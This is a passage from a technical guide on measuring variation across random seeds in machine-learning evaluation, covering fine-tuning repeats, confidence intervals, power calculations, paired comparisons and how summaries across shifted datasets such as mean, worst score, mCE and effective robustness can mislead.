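That reasoning holds for their larger differences. On question-answering datasets, the middle-layer probe scored 0.35 after training on a different task, while the language model's own probability for its answer scored 0.57 without any probe. That gap of 0.22 is too large to be explained by a seed effect of about 0.05. One competing method scored 0.24 in the same setting, which is 0.11 below the middle-layer probe. If its scores vary as much as the probe's, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation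 of about 0.07, so a gap of 0.11 could easily be chance. The middle layer's advantage over the top layer is better supported because both were run with five seeds. On SciQ, after training on a different task, the difference is 0.31, with a standard error of about 0.09.

### A large model fine-tuned three times

Fine-tuning a model with tens of billions of weights is expensive, so few teams repeat it. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) ran one configuration with three seeds while teaching a 36-billion-weight model from Alibaba's Qwen family to reason in Greek. They used LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small added matrices. The seeds changed the initial values of these matrices and the order of the data. The model always generated the most probable next word, so random sampling did not add to the differences between runs.

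| Seed | Average score (%) | Logic score (%) | Answers without the requested final line (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 76.2 | 56.2 | 10 |
| 43 | 68.7 | 35.6 | 41 |
| 44 | 76.4 | 54.0 | 3 |

The standard deviation of the average score across three runs was 4.4 points. Kirouane and Petrocheilos compare this with an error of ±3.4 points from having only 1,000 test questions, and conclude that variation from training was roughly twice as large as variation from sampling the questions. This comparison is loose because, if ±3.4 is a 95% interval, it corresponds to a standard deviation of about 1.7 points, which would make the ratio about 2.5. The standard deviation across runs is also very uncertain with only three runs, and its 95% interval is 2.3 to 27.7 points. Even at the low end, the choice of seed would matter at least as much as the choice of questions. After this check, they withdrew five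 conclusions they had drawn from single-run comparisons.

The low score may partly reflect how the model answered, since with seed 43 it often omitted the final line that the scoring program looked for. In another pair of runs, changing the seed cut the share of true statements that the model recognised as true from 84.7% to 17.3%, because it called them "unknown" instead. Kirouane and Petrocheilos read this as a shift in the model's default answer rather than a loss of ability.

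Other measures varied less. All three models wrote their reasoning in Greek, and the typical length of that reasoning was 132, 148 and 152 words. The lengths are better evidence of steadiness, because the Greek share was at its maximum and had little room to vary. The experiment covers a single configuration of one model and does not compare familiar with shifted data. It also cannot establish whether the spread is typical of large models, because this one sends each word through only a few of its many sub-networks, and random changes in that routing might add to the variation.

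### Pretrained image models with small spreads

Some fine-tuned models vary little between seeds, even on shifted data. *An Empirical Study of Pre-trained Model Selection for Out-of-Distribution Generalization and Calibration* (Naganuma, Hataya and colleagues, 2023) compared 100 pretrained image models and checked seven of them with three fine-tuning seeds each. It used four datasets that divide images by style or source. In PACS, for example, the models were trained on cartoons, photographs and sketches, then tested on art as the shifted data.

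The table gives the standard deviation of accuracy, in percentage points, for four of the seven models, first in distribution and then on the shifted set. ConvNeXt and ViT are newer designs than ResNet.

| Model | PACS | OfficeHome | DomainNet | VLCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.19, 1.32 | 0.38, 0.73 | 0.36, 0.31 | 0.58, 1.29 |
| ResNet-152 | 0.64, 0.52 | 0.45, 1.18 | 0.18, 0.51 | 0.62, 2.05 |
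| ConvNeXt-base | 0.40, 0.38 | 0.12, 0.77 | 0.13, 0.43 | 0.36, 0.28 |
| ViT-small | 0.18, 0.08 | 0.39, 0.97 | 0.25, 0.74 | 0.50, 0.22 |

The spread between runs was larger on the shifted set in 22 of the 28 pairings of seven models with four collections. The most striking increase was sevenfold, for ResNet-50 on PACS, but ViT-small's runs on the same collection varied less after the shift. Each spread comes from three runs, so any one of these ratios could be badly off, and the overall tendency is more believable than the individual figures.

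Test-set noise may account for part of the increase on PACS. ResNet-50 misclassified 3.5% of the familiar images and 17.2% of the art images, and measured accuracy varies more by chance at the higher error rate. PACS has about 10,000 images in four styles, an average of 2,500 per style. On a test set of that size, independent errors could give a standard deviation of up to about 0.8 points at the 17.2% error rate, compared with the 1.32 that Naganuma and colleagues measured. Lower accuracy cannot explain the results on DomainNet, where six of the seven models varied more on the shifted images than on the familiar ones, even though all seven were more accurate on the shifted images.

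Naganuma and colleagues call the effect of the seed negligible. This is reasonable for their purpose, because ConvNeXt-base beat ResNet-50 by 10.7 points on PACS, far more than any of these spreads. The seed's effect would not be negligible in a comparison of training algorithms. The paper cites earlier results in which the best algorithm improved a ResNet-50 on PACS by only 1.0 point over ordinary training, less than the standard deviation of 1.32 across its own three runs.

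### Certified robustness

The widest spread between seeds is in certified robustness. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* trained ten small networks on MNIST and measured their certified robustness on 100 test images. The networks' accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.057 points. For one size of permitted change to the images, the share proved robust averaged 54.3%, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points and a gap of about 83 points between the best and worst seeds.

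The contrast with accuracy is somewhat exaggerated because training stopped once a network reached 99.4% on the test set, which kept the accuracies close together. But the spread in certified robustness is far beyond test-set noise, which would give a standard deviation of at most 5 points if results on the 100 images were independent. On a second dataset, where the networks looked for frost in photographs of the surface of Mars, the standard deviation was close to that limit at five of the six sizes tested (4.9 to 6.3 points) and reached 11.8 only at the largest. The seed effect on MNIST also depended on the permitted change, falling to 22.3 points for a slightly smaller change and 20.5 for a slightly larger one. Results can't vary much between seeds when nearly every image can be proved safe, or almost none can.

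### What can be repeated when retraining is too expensive

Few teams can pretrain a large language model more than once. They can repeat later stages, but each kind of repetition measures only part of the variation.

| What is repeated | What changes | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Initial values of any new weights, order of the fine-tuning data, random augmentation | Pretraining |
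| Training a probe | The probe's initial weights and data order | All training of the language model |
| Testing with reworded prompts | The wording and layout of the question | All training |
| Sampling new answers | The random choice of words | All training and the prompt |

Repeated fine-tuning is the closest substitute for full retraining. McCoy and colleagues' experiment shows how much variation it can uncover, since all 100 runs shared their pretrained weights. But repeated fine-tuning can't reveal a weakness that a different pretraining run would have avoided. If every fine-tuned model inherits the same weakness from pretraining, all of them will fail on the same examples, and the small spread in their results will be misleading.

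Probe seeds measure even less, because the language model stays fixed. The five seeds in ProbeDrift show how reliably one can train a probe on Llama-3.1-8B's activations, but not how the same probe design would perform if Meta had trained the model again or someone had fine-tuned it. Repeating the probe on several language models gives some idea of how widely a result holds, but those models differ in data and architecture as well as seed.

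Prompt variants are useful when a model is available only through a company's interface. An evaluator might ask each question in five wordings and report how accuracy changes. Someone chose these wordings, so unlike seeds, they are not random draws from a known distribution. Five near-identical prompts will give a narrower spread than five very different ones. The evaluator should also check that each rewording keeps the same correct answer. The standard deviation across prompts describes sensitivity to those particular wordings, and a standard error based on it means little unless they represent the prompts users will write.

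Sampling a model's answers adds noise to its score, as random grain in test photographs does. If the model has a 50% chance of being right on 200 of 1,000 questions, its score has a standard deviation of about 0.7 points between passes through the test, and averaging ten passes cuts this to about 0.2. More passes make that one model's score more precise, but they don't show how much scores vary between training runs. Someone with only Kirouane and Petrocheilos's seed-43 model could sample its answers a hundred times without discovering that two other seeds scored about 76%.

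Teams that can afford several fine-tuning runs can measure both effects by sampling several sets of answers from each model. Suppose they fine-tune five models and score each on four passes. The scores of a single model have a standard deviation of 1.2 points between passes, and the five models' average scores have a standard deviation of 2 points. Each average still contains a quarter of the variance from sampling, so the variance due to fine-tuning is about

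2² − 1.2²/4 = 4 − 0.36 = 3.64

and its standard deviation is about 1.9 points. In this example, further passes would barely narrow the uncertainty about the pipeline's average score, and the team should spend any remaining compute on more fine-tuning runs.

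## How many runs are needed and what to report

The number of runs needed depends on how much scores vary between seeds and how small a difference the researchers want to detect. Three runs per method can be enough to confirm a ten-point gain on a test set where the seed shifts accuracy by a few tenths of a point. But on pixelated images, where D'Amour and colleagues found a standard deviation of 2.4 points across runs, detecting a two-point gain takes more than 20 runs of each method.

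### What a few runs can show

A *95% confidence interval* for the mean is a range calculated by a method that captures the true mean in 95% of repeated experiments. For k runs with mean m and standard deviation s, the interval is

m ± t · s/√k

The multiplier t comes from Student's t distribution. It exceeds the usual 1.96 because s is only an estimate, and a poor one when there are few runs. The multiplier is 4.30 for three runs, 2.78 for five and 2.26 for ten. In the earlier example of five runs with a mean of 62% and a standard deviation of 2 points, the interval is 62 ± 2.5. Using 1.96 would give 62 ± 1.8, which is too narrow.

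The standard deviation has an interval of its own. The table gives both as multiples of s, assuming that scores are roughly normal.

| Runs | 95% interval for the mean | 95% interval for the true standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | m ± 2.48 s | 0.52 s to 6.3 s |
| 5 | m ± 1.24 s | 0.60 s to 2.9 s |
| 10 | m ± 0.72 s | 0.69 s to 1.8 s |
| 20 | m ± 0.47 s | 0.76 s to 1.5 s |
| 50 | m ± 0.28 s | 0.84 s to 1.2 s |

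Claims about stability need more runs than most papers have. Suppose researchers want to show that augmentation narrows the spread between seeds. With three runs of each method, one standard deviation must be more than six times the other for the difference to be significant at the 5% level. With ten runs each, a factor of two is enough.

Many programs offer the percentile bootstrap instead of the t interval. It repeatedly resamples the observed scores with replacement and takes the middle 95% of the resample means. Krishnamachari (2026), in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, recommends the bootstrap as a default for engineering experiments but warns that percentile intervals are too narrow below about eight runs. With three runs, one resample in 27 consists of the lowest score three times, and the same share consists of the highest. Each share is more than 2.5%, so the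 interval runs from the lowest score to the highest. If scores are symmetric around the true mean, all three fall on the same side of it in a quarter of experiments, so the nominal 95% interval misses the mean 25% of the time.

In *Adaptive Observation Control for Active Visual Recognition*, Li, Wang and Wang (2026) compared two versions of a classifier that examines a picture through a series of close-ups. One version also blurs the edges of wide close-ups. They trained each version with three seeds on part of ImageNet-R and tested it on the rest, so this was not an out-of-distribution test. The version with blurring averaged 0.10 points higher, with a 95% interval from −0.62 to 0.82, so three seeds were too few to show which version was better. In their earlier single runs, the version without blurring had led by 0.77 points.

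An interval that includes zero does not show that two methods are equally good. To support that claim, Krishnamachari advises researchers to choose in advance the largest difference they would ignore, then check that the whole interval lies within that distance of zero. Li, Wang and Wang say that their blurring result does not establish equivalence. It would pass this check only if they had been willing to ignore a difference of more than 0.82 points.

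### Choosing the number of runs

The *power* of a test is the probability that it detects a real difference of a given size. Suppose two methods have the same standard deviation σ across runs, and their true means differ by δ. For 80% power at the 5% significance level, each method needs about

n = 15.7 · (σ/δ)²

runs. The constant is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 sets the false-positive rate and 0.84 sets the power. With a standard deviation of 2.4 points and a difference of 2 points, n is 15.7 × 1.44, or about 23 runs of each method. Halving the difference quadruples the number of runs.

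The number of runs needed also varies greatly between test sets. The next table shows the results of applying the formula to the spreads that D'Amour and colleagues found for a ResNet-50, rounded up to whole runs.

| Test images | Standard deviation (points) | Runs per method to detect 2 points | Runs per method to detect 0.5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixelated | 2.4 | 23 | 362 |
| Altered contrast | 0.8 | 3 | 41 |
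| Motion blur | 0.7 | 2 | 31 |
| Altered brightness | 0.3 | 1 | 6 |
| ObjectNet | 0.2 | 1 | 3 |

Researchers can score each trained model on every test set, so they need enough runs for the noisiest set they want to make a claim about. They may also choose not to make claims about small differences on that set.

The formula assumes the standard deviation is known. Using the t distribution instead adds about one run per method, raising 23 to 24. It sometimes adds two when the formula gives a very small number. Even when the formula gives one run, more are needed in practice, because a single run gives no estimate of the spread.

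A larger problem is that σ usually comes from a small pilot experiment. If three pilot runs have a standard deviation of 2.4 points, the interval for the true value is about 1.2 to 15 points, which puts the required number of runs between about 6 and 900. With an estimate from 50 runs, like the one behind the table, the requirement is about 16 to 35 runs. The two methods may also have different spreads, in which case 15.7σ² can be replaced by 7.85(σ_A² + σ_B²), and the most efficient plan gives more runs to the method that varies more.

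Krishnamachari suggests at least ten seeds and considers 30 comfortable. Ten runs per method give 80% power to detect a difference of about 1.3 standard deviations, which is roughly 0.3 points on ObjectNet but more than 3 points on pixelated images. Ten is a reasonable default when the spread is unknown, but it may be too few for a useful comparison. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer explain similar calculations for reinforcement learning in *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018). They warn that error rates can differ from those planned when scores violate a test's assumptions, for example when runs split into a high-scoring group and a low-scoring one.

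### What to vary between runs

Bouthillier and colleagues recommend randomising as many sources of variation as possible, including initial weights, data order, dropout, augmentation and the split of the data. Holding some of them fixed makes scores look more consistent, but it can make their mean less reliable. For k runs that share a fixed choice, the variance of the mean is

Var(mean) = V/k + ((k − 1)/k) · ρ · V

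V is the variance of a single run's score, and ρ is the average correlation between runs that share the choice. As k grows, the first term shrinks but the second approaches ρV, so the mean can never be more reliable than the mean of 1/ρ fully independent runs.

Suppose a pipeline's scores have a variance of 4, of which 1 comes from the data order and 3 from everything else. The mean of ten runs with different data orders has a variance of 4/10, so its standard error is 0.63 points. If all ten runs use the same order, the correlation ρ between runs is 1/4, and the variance of the mean is 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.25 × 4 = 1.3. The true standard error rises to 1.14 points. But the variance between these runs is only 3, so the researchers report a standard error of √(3/10), or 0.55 points, which makes the result look more precise than if they had varied the order.

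Tuning, the search for good settings such as the learning rate, is also partly random. Bouthillier and colleagues repeated it 20 times with each of three search methods and found that, on average, it caused about as much variance as the initial weights. In their ideal procedure, every run starts with its own search. If each search takes T trial trainings, k runs require about k × T trainings. Searching once and reusing the settings requires only about k + T trainings, but a lucky or unlucky search then affects every run.

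They compared the two procedures on five tasks. For 100 runs, the ideal procedure took 1,070 hours and the faster one took 21. The reliability of the faster procedure's mean depended on what varied between runs. When only the initial weights changed, the mean of 100 runs was no more reliable than that of about two ideal runs, even on the task where this approach worked best. When everything except tuning varied, it was as reliable as the mean of between 2 and 100 ideal runs, depending on the task. The extra randomisation required no additional compute.

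Some of this benefit came from new data splits, which also changed the test examples. A shifted test set normally stays fixed, so researchers may gain less by randomising everything else. They can still re-split the training and validation data for each run, as long as neither part includes shifted test images.

### Deciding whether one method is better

A difference between two means can be statistically significant but too small to matter. Bouthillier and colleagues propose a rule based on P(A > B), the probability that a single run of method A scores higher than a single run of method B. They estimate it by pairing the runs and counting wins:

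P(A > B) = (pairs in which A scores higher) / k

They then resample the pairs with the percentile bootstrap to get a 95% interval. They declare A better if the interval's lower end is above 0.5 and its upper end is above 0.75. The first condition makes chance an unlikely explanation, and the second rejects differences that are real but probably too small to matter.

For example, if A wins 21 of 29 pairs, the estimate is 72% and the interval is roughly 55 to 86%, so A passes. If A wins 174 of 300 pairs, the estimate is 58% and the interval is about 52 to 64%. A is probably better on average, but its advantage is too small to pass. Passing shows only that the data are compatible with P(A > B) = 0.75, not that the true probability is at least that high.

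They chose 0.75 because it separated chance fluctuations from typical published improvements on their five tasks. If both methods' scores are normally distributed with equal spread, this threshold corresponds to a gap of about 0.95 standard deviations between their means. That gap would be 2.3 points on D'Amour and colleagues' pixelated images and 0.2 points on ObjectNet. Researchers should also report the difference in points, because a method can pass on a test set where runs barely vary even if the gain has no practical value.

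Bouthillier and colleagues tested the rule by simulating pairs of methods using the variances from their experiments. A false positive means declaring a winner when neither method is better, and a false negative means missing an advantage large enough to matter. All the rates are approximate.

| Comparison | Runs per method | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference between single scores | 1 | 10% | 75% |
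| Difference between averages | 50 | under 5% | 90% |
| P(A > B) with threshold 0.75 | 50 | 5% | 30% |

The comparison of averages did badly despite its 50 runs because it required a gap of about two standard deviations, the size of a typical published improvement. Averaging makes smaller gaps detectable, but a fixed threshold still excludes them. An ordinary t-test avoids this problem because its threshold depends on the spread of the results and the number of runs, so it is a reasonable alternative to the P(A > B) rule. For someone who will train each method once, the P(A > B) rule has the advantage of measuring how likely A is to beat B.

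A separate calculation in the same paper gives 29 runs per method for false positive and false negative rates of 5% each when the true P(A > B) is 0.75, and 181 runs when it is 0.6. Since the simulations with 50 runs still missed about 30% of meaningful advantages, 29 is better treated as a minimum.

### When to pair runs

If a lucky data split helps both methods, comparing them on the same split removes some of that luck from the difference. Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, gives the size of the benefit for k pairs:

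Var(paired difference) = Var(independent difference) − (2/k) · Cov(A, B)

Cov(A, B) is the covariance between the two methods' scores under the same seed. If the methods have equal spread and their scores have correlation ρ, pairing multiplies the standard error by √(1 − ρ). A correlation of 0.5 is as good as doubling the number of runs. A correlation of zero gives no benefit, and a negative one makes the comparison less precise. (Bouthillier and colleagues' appendix gives the standard deviation of an unpaired difference as σ_A + σ_B, but the variances are what add, so it should be √(σ_A² + σ_B²).)

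Sharma tested pairing in an economic simulator, where a learning program set taxes with or without a universal basic income. Across 22 shared seeds, the correlations between the two versions ranged from 0.68 to 0.99. In one comparison, basic income changed a measure of wealth inequality by −0.039. Pairing the runs by seed gave an interval of −0.052 to −0.027, while treating them as independent gave −0.097 to 0.018. Sharma suggests that the seed largely determined which of a few tax regimes both versions settled into.

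Paired runs of image classifiers may not do well or badly together, because of the instability that Summers and Dinneen found. Pairing is more promising when the runs share something with a lasting effect, such as a data split or a partly trained model.

In the three-seed results of Li, Wang and Wang, pairing runs made the difference between versions much less variable in some cases but not in others. One of their versions continues training from another and learns when to stop looking at close-ups. On photographs of birds, it scored 0.44 points higher than the version it started from. The paired differences had a standard deviation of only 0.02 points, compared with the 0.26 expected from independent runs. On ImageNet-R, the paired differences between the same two versions had a standard deviation of 0.42 points, slightly more than the 0.39 expected from independent runs. With only three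 pairs, any of these estimates could be far from the true value.

Pairing also gives the t interval fewer degrees of freedom, which makes its multiplier larger. With three runs of each method, the multiplier is 4.30 for paired runs and 2.78 for independent runs with equal spread. With ten runs, the multipliers are 2.26 and 2.10. Bouthillier and colleagues advise pairing when in doubt, which is sensible with ten or more runs but can make the interval much wider with three. Researchers should choose the analysis before they see the scores, so they cannot pick whichever interval looks better.

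As with AugMix, giving both methods the same seed does not ensure that they share any randomness. Bouthillier and colleagues used separate seeds for data splitting, data order and augmentation. The version of PyTorch they used had one global generator for the model, so they seeded it before setting the initial weights and again before dropout. Both runs of a pair should also use the same hardware and software. If the methods have different architectures, the same initialisation seed produces weights that do not correspond, so pairing on it is unlikely to help.

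### Why resampling the test examples is not enough

Retraining takes a lot of compute, so some researchers train each method once and resample the test examples instead. This shows whether one trained model would probably beat the other on more examples from the same source, but not whether the winning method would win again if it were retrained.

Reimers and Gurevych (2018), in *Why Comparing Single Performance Scores Does Not Allow to Draw Conclusions*, demonstrated the difference by comparing a method with itself. For each of seven text-labelling tasks, such as finding names in news articles, they trained 100,000 networks that differed only in their random seeds, then randomly divided each set into two groups. A sound test of the method should find a significant difference in about 5% of pairs of networks. Resampling the test examples gave a significant difference in 10.7 to 34.5% of pairs,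 depending on the task.

Choosing the best of many runs on validation data did not solve the problem. When Reimers and Gurevych selected the best of 50 networks from each group, 9.4 to 29.1% of the comparisons were still significant. Validation scores only weakly predicted test scores, with rank correlations between −0.02 and 0.42.

These were small networks from 2018, and the false-positive rate will differ for other pipelines, depending on how large the real differences between runs are compared with test-set noise. Jordan found almost no real differences on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, so resampling should be much less misleading there. But most of the spread on D'Amour and colleagues' pixelated images came from real differences. If scores there are roughly normal, resampling 50,000 images would give a significant difference for nearly nine in ten pairs of runs from the same pipeline.

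Li, Wang and Wang resampled all 50,000 ImageNet validation images to compare two trained models and found a difference of −0.21 points, with an interval from −0.40 to −0.02. They state that the interval describes the uncertainty from sampling images for those two fixed models, and that measuring variation across training seeds requires repeated runs.

When a claim is about a training method, the sample size is the number of runs. If five runs each produce a model that is scored on 10,000 images, the sample size is five. Treating the 50,000 results as independent observations of the method is the kind of mistake Krishnamachari calls pseudoreplication. Krishnamachari recommends reducing each run to one score before calculating an interval.

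Ignoring variation between seeds can make published comparisons look more convincing than they are. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) cites an estimate that 86% of medical-imaging classification papers had more than a 5% probability of falsely claiming that their method was better. That estimate did not include seed variation. The paper adds this variation in simulations and finds that researchers then need stronger evidence to claim an improvement, though it describes the work as preliminary.

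### Keeping the cost down

Repeated training can take too much compute. Li, Wang and Wang estimate that one 50-epoch run of their model on ImageNet took about 210 GPU-hours. At that rate, training two methods 23 times each would take about 9,700 GPU-hours, or more than four months on the three GPUs they used. *Position* (2024), a paper on benchmarks in reinforcement learning, found that reliable bootstrap intervals required more than 100 seeds per combination of algorithm and environment. It estimates that experiments on that scale would need at least 20 to 50 times more compute.

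These costs are a good reason not to demand 30 runs from everyone, but they do not make a single run more informative. A team that can only do three runs can report them with an interval wide enough to reflect the small sample. Three runs may be enough to detect an effect as large as augmentation's 10.7-point gain on ImageNet-R. For a gain of half a point on a noisy test set, the team should say that its experiment cannot rank the methods.

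Bouthillier and colleagues' comparison shows that tuning hyperparameters once and varying everything else usually saves the most compute. Pairing the two methods' runs can also help if they share a split or checkpoint that affects both methods. Researchers can also publish every run's predictions so others can compare new methods with the same baseline without retraining it.

Another option is to start with five to ten runs, estimate the spread and then calculate how many more to train. The researchers should fix this plan in advance, because if they test for significance after every new run and stop as soon as they find it, they will get more false positives than the nominal 5%. Measuring the spread on a smaller model or a shorter training run is riskier, since the real differences between Jordan's networks were far larger after 4 passes through the data than after 64.

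### What to report

*Exposing Blind Spots in Deep Imbalanced Regression Evaluation* (2026) is a good model for the basic details. It lists its ten seeds and states that each controls the split between training and validation data, the initial weights, data order, dropout and random draws during data loading. It also gives the total number of runs (nine datasets × seven methods × ten seeds, or 630) and warns that other hardware may not reproduce the results bit for bit. A report on robustness should include the following:

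- The number of runs of each method, including any that crashed or failed to learn.
- What varied between runs and what stayed fixed, such as pretrained weights or a saved set of augmented images.
- Every run's score on every test set. Readers can then see whether the runs fall into groups and calculate P(A > B) themselves.
- The mean with a standard deviation or standard error, named as such, and the method used for any confidence interval.
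- The tuning budget for each method, including how many settings the researchers tried and which data they used to choose among them. A method that received 200 trials has an unfair advantage over a baseline that received five.
- The rule for choosing the final model within each run. One of Li, Wang and Wang's versions scored 85.9% on ImageNet-R at its best epoch and 84.9% at its last, and they chose the best epoch using the same images they reported on.
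- The average over all runs as the main result, not the best seed. With normal scores, the best of ten runs is typically about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, which would be 3.7 points on the pixelated images.

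## Combining results from several shifted datasets

Researchers usually combine a method's scores on several shifted datasets into one number to rank it against other methods. Each way of combining the scores gives some datasets more influence than others, so two reasonable summaries can produce different rankings of the same methods, even if every score is exact.

### What each summary hides

Suppose methods A and B have the accuracies below on two shifted datasets. The last column shows the ratio of each method's error rate to that of an older baseline model, averaged over the two datasets. The baseline's error rate is 80% on dataset 1 and 60% on dataset 2.

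| Method | Dataset 1 | Dataset 2 | Mean | Worst | Average rank | Error relative to baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 40% | 55% | 40% | 1.5 | 69% |
| B | 62% | 47% | 54.5% | 47% | 1.5 | 68% |

A has the higher mean. B has the better worst score and the lower relative error, and the two methods tie on average rank.

The mean can hide poor performance on one dataset because better results on others offset it. *Where Detectors Fail* (2026) compared fake-news detectors on Chinese posts about different topics. Two detectors had average accuracies of 91.58% and 91.63%, but scored 86.96% and 89.66% on their weakest topics. A third averaged 88.65%, ranging from 97.37% on military news to 75.00% on science.

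The mean also depends on how the datasets are weighted. *Latent Undertow* (2026), a study of probes on a Llama model, held out 29 datasets in turn and weighted accuracy by the number of examples, which lets the largest datasets dominate. Equal weights avoid this but count near-duplicates twice. *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks* (2021) calls two corruptions overlapping when networks that resist one tend to resist the other. ImageNet-C contains three kinds of random noise, so a method that helps with noise in general gets credit three times. Averaging within each category of corruption first would reduce this repeated credit.

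The worst score shows where a model is weak, but it is less stable than the average and tends to be too low. If nine datasets are equally hard and each score has an independent standard error of 1 point, the lowest score will typically be about 1.5 points below the true value. Averaging across runs before taking the worst score can also hide weaknesses in individual models. Suppose one run scores 80% and 60% on two datasets, and another scores 60% and 80%. Both datasets average 70%, yet each model has a worst score of 60%. For someone who will use a single model, the relevant figure is 60%, which comes from taking the worst score within each run and then averaging.

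The worst score can also depend on which datasets are included. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) gives an example with coloured digits, where one group of images reverses the usual relation between colour and label. Standard methods did badly on that group. Adding another group with the usual relation left the worst score far from the median, but adding one with the reversed relation brought the two scores much closer together.

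Ranking methods within each dataset prevents a dataset with large score differences from dominating the combined result. Wiles and colleagues ranked their 19 methods for each dataset and seed and reported the median rank for unseen-data shift. But ranks discard the size of each difference and depend on which other methods are included. In the example above, adding a method C that scores 65% and 35% puts A ahead, with an average rank of 1.5 against B's 2. If C scores 50% and 44% instead, B leads by the same margin.

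Relative error is the idea behind the mean corruption error, or mCE, the summary that Hendrycks and Dietterich designed for ImageNet-C. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018), an earlier version of their paper, gives the formula. If E(s, c) is the error rate on corruption c at severity s, then

CE(c) = Σₛ E(s, c) for the network / Σₛ E(s, c) for AlexNet

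and the mCE is the average of CE(c) over the 15 corruptions. The division stops corruptions that are hard for every network from dominating. It also makes a point of error count for more where AlexNet made few errors. In the example, swapping the baseline's two error rates gives A 62.5% and B 65%, which puts A ahead. *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) reports the plain average alongside the mCE and specifies which AlexNet figures it used, because researchers have processed ImageNet-C in slightly different ways.

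### Accuracy beyond what one would expect

A method may do better under shift only because it is more accurate in general. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave et al., 2020) gives the example of a model that scores 80% in distribution and 75% under shift, and another that scores 90% and 76%. The second model is more accurate on the shifted data, but its accuracy drops 14 points, compared with 5 for the first.

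To separate the two effects, they fitted a line to ordinary models, with in-distribution accuracy on one axis and accuracy under shift on the other. Let β(x) be the accuracy under shift that this line predicts for a model with in-distribution accuracy x. The *effective robustness* of a model f is

ρ(f) = accuracy under shift − β(in-distribution accuracy)

Suppose ordinary models with 76% accuracy in distribution score 63% under shift, and those with 80% score 68%. A method raises a model's in-distribution accuracy from 76% to 80% and its accuracy under shift from 63% to 70%. The model gains 7 points under shift, but 5 of them are expected from its higher in-distribution accuracy, so its effective robustness is 2 points.

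Taori and colleagues call the full 7 points *relative robustness* and argue that a useful method should improve both relative and effective robustness. On pairs of similar video frames, adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points, but adversarially trained ResNet-50s were on average 8.5 points less accurate on these frames than the ordinary ResNet-50.

Across 204 ImageNet models, most techniques gave no effective robustness on natural shifts. Among models more accurate than a ResNet-50, the main exceptions were trained on much more data, and even their gains on new test sets were small. Three of these models gained 2.1, 1.5 and 1.1 points of effective robustness, while another, trained on 300 million images, scored −0.23.

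Some researchers divide accuracy under shift by in-distribution accuracy instead. *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (2026) uses this ratio and checks it against the distance from the line. The two measures rank models identically when their in-distribution accuracy is equal, but may rank them differently when it isn't. In the example above, the ratio rises from 0.83 to 0.85 between the two ordinary models, although both have an effective robustness of zero.

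### How well the line holds

Effective robustness is only meaningful if ordinary models lie close to a line. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, tested this with more than 3,000 models. They used the probit transform Φ⁻¹, which converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve: 50% becomes 0, and 84% becomes about 1. On this scale, the relation is

Φ⁻¹(accuracy under shift) ≈ a · Φ⁻¹(in-distribution accuracy) + b

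The table shows R², the share of the variation that the line explains.

| Training data | Shifted test data | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | New images from a repeat of the collection | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images | Later years, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| CIFAR-10 | Altered brightness | 519 | 0.940 |
| Camera traps, pretrained models | New cameras | 66 | 0.881 |
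| Camera traps, models trained from scratch | New cameras | 63 | 0.536 |

On CIFAR-10 and several other datasets, changing a model's size, training time or amount of training data moved it along the line but not away from it.

This is consistent with the weak correlations between test sets that Jordan found across seeds. Miller and colleagues' models differ by tens of points in in-distribution accuracy, whereas Jordan's ImageNet runs differed in true accuracy by only a few hundredths of a point. The line predicts almost no variation under shift from such a small difference, so nearly all the variation between seeds is scatter around it, and the line can be useless for choosing a seed even if it ranks pipelines well.

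The relation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy also fails for some shifts. On tumour images from a new hospital, models with 95% in-distribution accuracy scored anywhere from about 50% (chance) to 95%. The variation remained high even after Miller and colleagues averaged ten runs of each model, so random seeds were not the only cause. Strong augmentation reduced the variation but did not eliminate it.

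On CIFAR-10 images with random noise, R² was only 0.44. Miller and colleagues explain this with a simple model in which each class is a cloud of normally distributed points. When the shift only rescales the clouds and moves their centres in a random direction, the theory predicts an almost straight line for linear classifiers with many input dimensions. The line may no longer be straight if the shift changes the clouds' shape, as uniform noise does. When they gave the noise the same covariance as the images, R² rose to 0.93, consistent with the theory.

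Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) showed in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* that higher in-distribution accuracy can go with lower accuracy under shift. They warn that in such cases, researchers who select models by in-distribution accuracy will miss the ones that perform best under shift.

Accuracy can also fall on a group of examples even when the line rises. Suppose a better model raises accuracy from 60% to 80% on three-quarters of a shifted dataset and lowers it from 50% to 30% on the rest. Overall accuracy still rises from 57.5% to 67.5%. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched for such groups by recording which examples each of hundreds or thousands of models got right. On chest X-rays from another hospital system, in-distribution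 accuracy correlated at 0.86 with accuracy on the full set and at −0.60 with accuracy on 55,000 of its 71,433 images. Models that were better overall did worse on patients with certain conditions of the chest lining.

Salaudeen and colleagues chose these images to make the correlation as negative as possible, so one would expect the search to find some negative values. However, they also checked the result on models that the search had not used, and random subsets of the images kept the positive correlation. Group sizes varied widely. On PACS, the largest group with a correlation below −0.3 had only 250 of 3,929 images. In the preprint, they wrote that the overall correlation is "often" an artifact of aggregation, but they softened this to "can be" in the published version.

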